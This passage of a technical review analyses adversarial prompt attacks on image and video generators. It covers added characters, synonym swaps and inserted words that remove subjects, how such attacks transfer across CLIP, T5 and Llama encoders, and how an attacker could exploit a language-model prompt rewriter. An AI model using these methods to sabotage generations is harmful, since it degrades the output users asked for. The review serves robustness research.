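An attacker might do more harm by supplying a misleading embedding than by removing the embedding. Starodubcev and colleagues computed the difference between the embeddings for "Modern car" and "Old car", multiplied it by a weight and added it to the original embedding, which visibly changed the style of the car. An attacker who controls only the prompt can't amplify the difference like this. T5 also seems to have more influence than CLIP when the two encoders conflict, as in *TWIST*'s backdoor test on FLUX.

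A generator can also contain CLIP without depending on it. HiDream-Fast, another open model, has both a CLIP encoder and a Llama language model. Its CLIP score on short prompts stayed at 30.3 without CLIP's pooled embedding but fell to 20.2 without Llama.

FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image don't use CLIP, but their text encoders are public, so an attacker can run the same search on them. Testing each candidate takes more computation, roughly 200 times as much per token on FLUX.2's encoder as on CLIP. The higher token limits help the attacker, because these generators don't cut off text added to the end of a fairly long prompt.

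Characters added to the end of a prompt can also affect different vectors in the new encoders. T5 is bidirectional, so they can alter the vectors of all the earlier words. Qwen2.5-VL is causal like CLIP, but Qwen-Image's template places only a few markers after the user's text. This leaves far fewer later vectors to alter than in Stable Diffusion 1, where padding fills the unused positions.

The template also puts a fixed instruction in front of the prompt, asking for a description of colours, shapes, quantities and so on. An attacker can include the instruction in the search. *i1* tried a similar instruction with two Qwen3-VL encoders and found small, mixed effects on picture quality. The instruction's effect on altered prompts is unknown.

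### Prompts that moved from one generator to another

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* tested DALL-E 2 and Midjourney with randomly chosen prompts from its attack, ATM. The examples include the silver salmon with a feather in DALL-E 2 and a zebra with a giraffe in Midjourney. The paper presents these as proof that the attack transfers, but gives no success rate.

The examples also provide little evidence about other encoders. DALL-E 2 uses CLIP as well, and Midjourney hasn't disclosed what it uses. Most of the prompts name a second subject, which any competent encoder would register. "A photo of a warthog and a traitor" is more interesting because the added word changes what "warthog" means in Stable Diffusion, but one Midjourney picture isn't enough to show that this happens reliably there.

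An attack seems more likely to transfer when its prompt relies on meaning or a familiar spelling, as some of Millière's made-up words do, than when it exploits one model's boundaries, like the prompts Zhao and colleagues tuned to tell models apart.

### Video generators with CLIP, T5 and Llama

The nearest thing to a comparison of encoders is a study of video generators, *T2VAttack* (2025). Li, Min and colleagues attacked four text-to-video models, using prompts that all four handled well before the attack. They adapted the query-free attack to each model's own encoder and let it add five characters. They also tested two attacks of their own, which generate videos during the search. One replaces up to three words with synonyms, and the other adds one word to the front of the prompt.

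The figures show how far each attack lowered the match between video and prompt, on a scale where the unattacked models scored between 79.8 and 83.0:

| Model | Text encoder attacked | Five added characters | Synonyms | One added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 3.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 2.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 30.1 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 0.8 | 24.2 | 21.4 |

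The query-free attack barely worked on any of these models. It did the most damage to the one with CLIP and the least to the one with Llama, as one would expect if newer encoders resist stray characters better. But it lowered the score of ModelScope, the model with CLIP, by only 4%, compared with 27% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. ModelScope is built on Stable Diffusion and also uses CLIP, so something other than the encoder must explain most of that difference.

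*T2VAttack* attributes the failure to a "fundamental decoupling" between text embeddings and video content. On ModelScope, how far the characters moved the embedding had almost no correlation with the damage to the video. But the cosine similarity between the original and altered prompts fell by only 0.14 to 0.26 on average. A similar fall on Xia and colleagues' long prompts didn't harm still images either, so the weak result may not be specific to video. Adding one word moved the embedding about as far (0.21) but did far more damage.

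The word attacks worked about equally well with all three kinds of encoder. With CogVideoX, which uses T5, changing "drinking" to "drink" in "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" removed the panda from the video. Adding "diffuser" before a prompt about a cyclist removed the cyclist and the bicycle.

These numbers may overstate the attacks' effect, because the attacks minimise the same video-text score that the paper reports, and the one-word attack keeps the worst of 64 videos. With eight tries instead of 64, the one-word attack lowered ModelScope's score by only 11.9 points, and each doubling of the number of tries added about four or five more. If that trend held for fewer tries, a single random word would barely lower the score. Many of the added words also name a new subject, as in "pomelo a cat eating food out of a bowl", so part of the drop may come from videos that correctly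 include the new subject.

The meaning of the added word seems to matter for every encoder. Scrambling the word's letters, for example by turning "diffuser" into "dIffsuer", reduced the damage on all four models. It fell from 25.1 to 19.8 points with CLIP, and from 21.4 to 15.9 with Llama.

An added word also lowered ModelScope's score more at the start of the prompt (25.1 points) than at the end (20.0 points). This fits CLIP's causal design, in which a word can affect the encoding of later words but not earlier ones.

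The four models differ in size, design and training data as well as in their encoders. HunyuanVideo complicates the comparison further because, according to Starodubcev and colleagues, it also uses a pooled embedding. The results show that replacing CLIP doesn't prevent word attacks, but they can't show how much any encoder helps resist them.

### Altered prompts on the newest image generators

Few published studies test altered prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or Qwen-Image, apart from the backdoor experiments. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) made ordinary changes to image descriptions, without searching for the most damaging ones. The average CLIP score of FLUX-1.1-Pro, a commercial model, went from 32.05 to 32.00. A search might still find weaknesses that are hard to hit by accident, so this result doesn't establish that the model is robust.

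A study with a different aim shows that a longer token limit doesn't make added text harmless. Ozaki, Jinnno and colleagues (2025), in *TextTIGER*, took captions of landmarks and added the introduction of the matching Wikipedia article. They then compared the generated pictures with real photographs using DINO, an image model that doesn't depend on CLIP (higher is better):

| Generator | Caption only | Caption and article |
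|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| FLUX | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 40.4 | 20.2 |

Adding the article helped FLUX but halved the score of Qwen-Image, which has by far the highest token limit. When Ozaki and colleagues added a suitably short summary of the article instead, Qwen-Image scored between 52 and 55, so the facts weren't the problem. The other generators may have cut off some of the longer articles, which would have protected them from part of the text. Nobody chose these additions to cause harm, and an attacker who searched for harmful ones might do considerably more damage.

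### When a language model rewrites the prompt

Some services use a language model to expand a short prompt into a detailed description, and give the text encoder that description instead of the original prompt. OpenAI's service did this by default with DALL-E 3. FLUX.2 offers it as an option called "caption upsampling", which is off by default in Hugging Face's library.

Rewriting the prompt with a language model should remove most stray characters. Given "A black bic)cle against a brick wall", the language model would probably write a clean sentence about a bicycle, so the image generator's encoder would not receive the bracket. The new prompt would also be longer, and character attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked less well on longer prompts.

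Prompt rewriting offers less protection against ordinary words. If the prompt mentions a salmon and a feather, a good rewriter should keep the feather and may describe it in detail. That could make the picture worse by giving the feather more weight, or better by stating clearly that both objects should appear.

Adding one word to the prompt lowered HunyuanVideo's score by 21.4 points, and a version of the attack that aims to freeze the motion cut its motion score from 72.1 to 42.2. *T2VAttack* therefore goes too far in saying that the model's rewriting mechanism neutralises the added-word attack. HunyuanVideo did lose less than the other three models to added words, but its different encoder may be the reason, and no test compares the model with and without rewriting.

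An attacker can also target the rewriter. With FLUX.2's recommended setting, a given prompt is rewritten nearly the same way each time, so anyone with a copy of the software can check which errors survive. Like a spelling corrector, the rewriter might change some misspellings to the wrong word. The image generator would then receive a fluent, detailed prompt about the wrong thing, with no odd characters for a later check to find.
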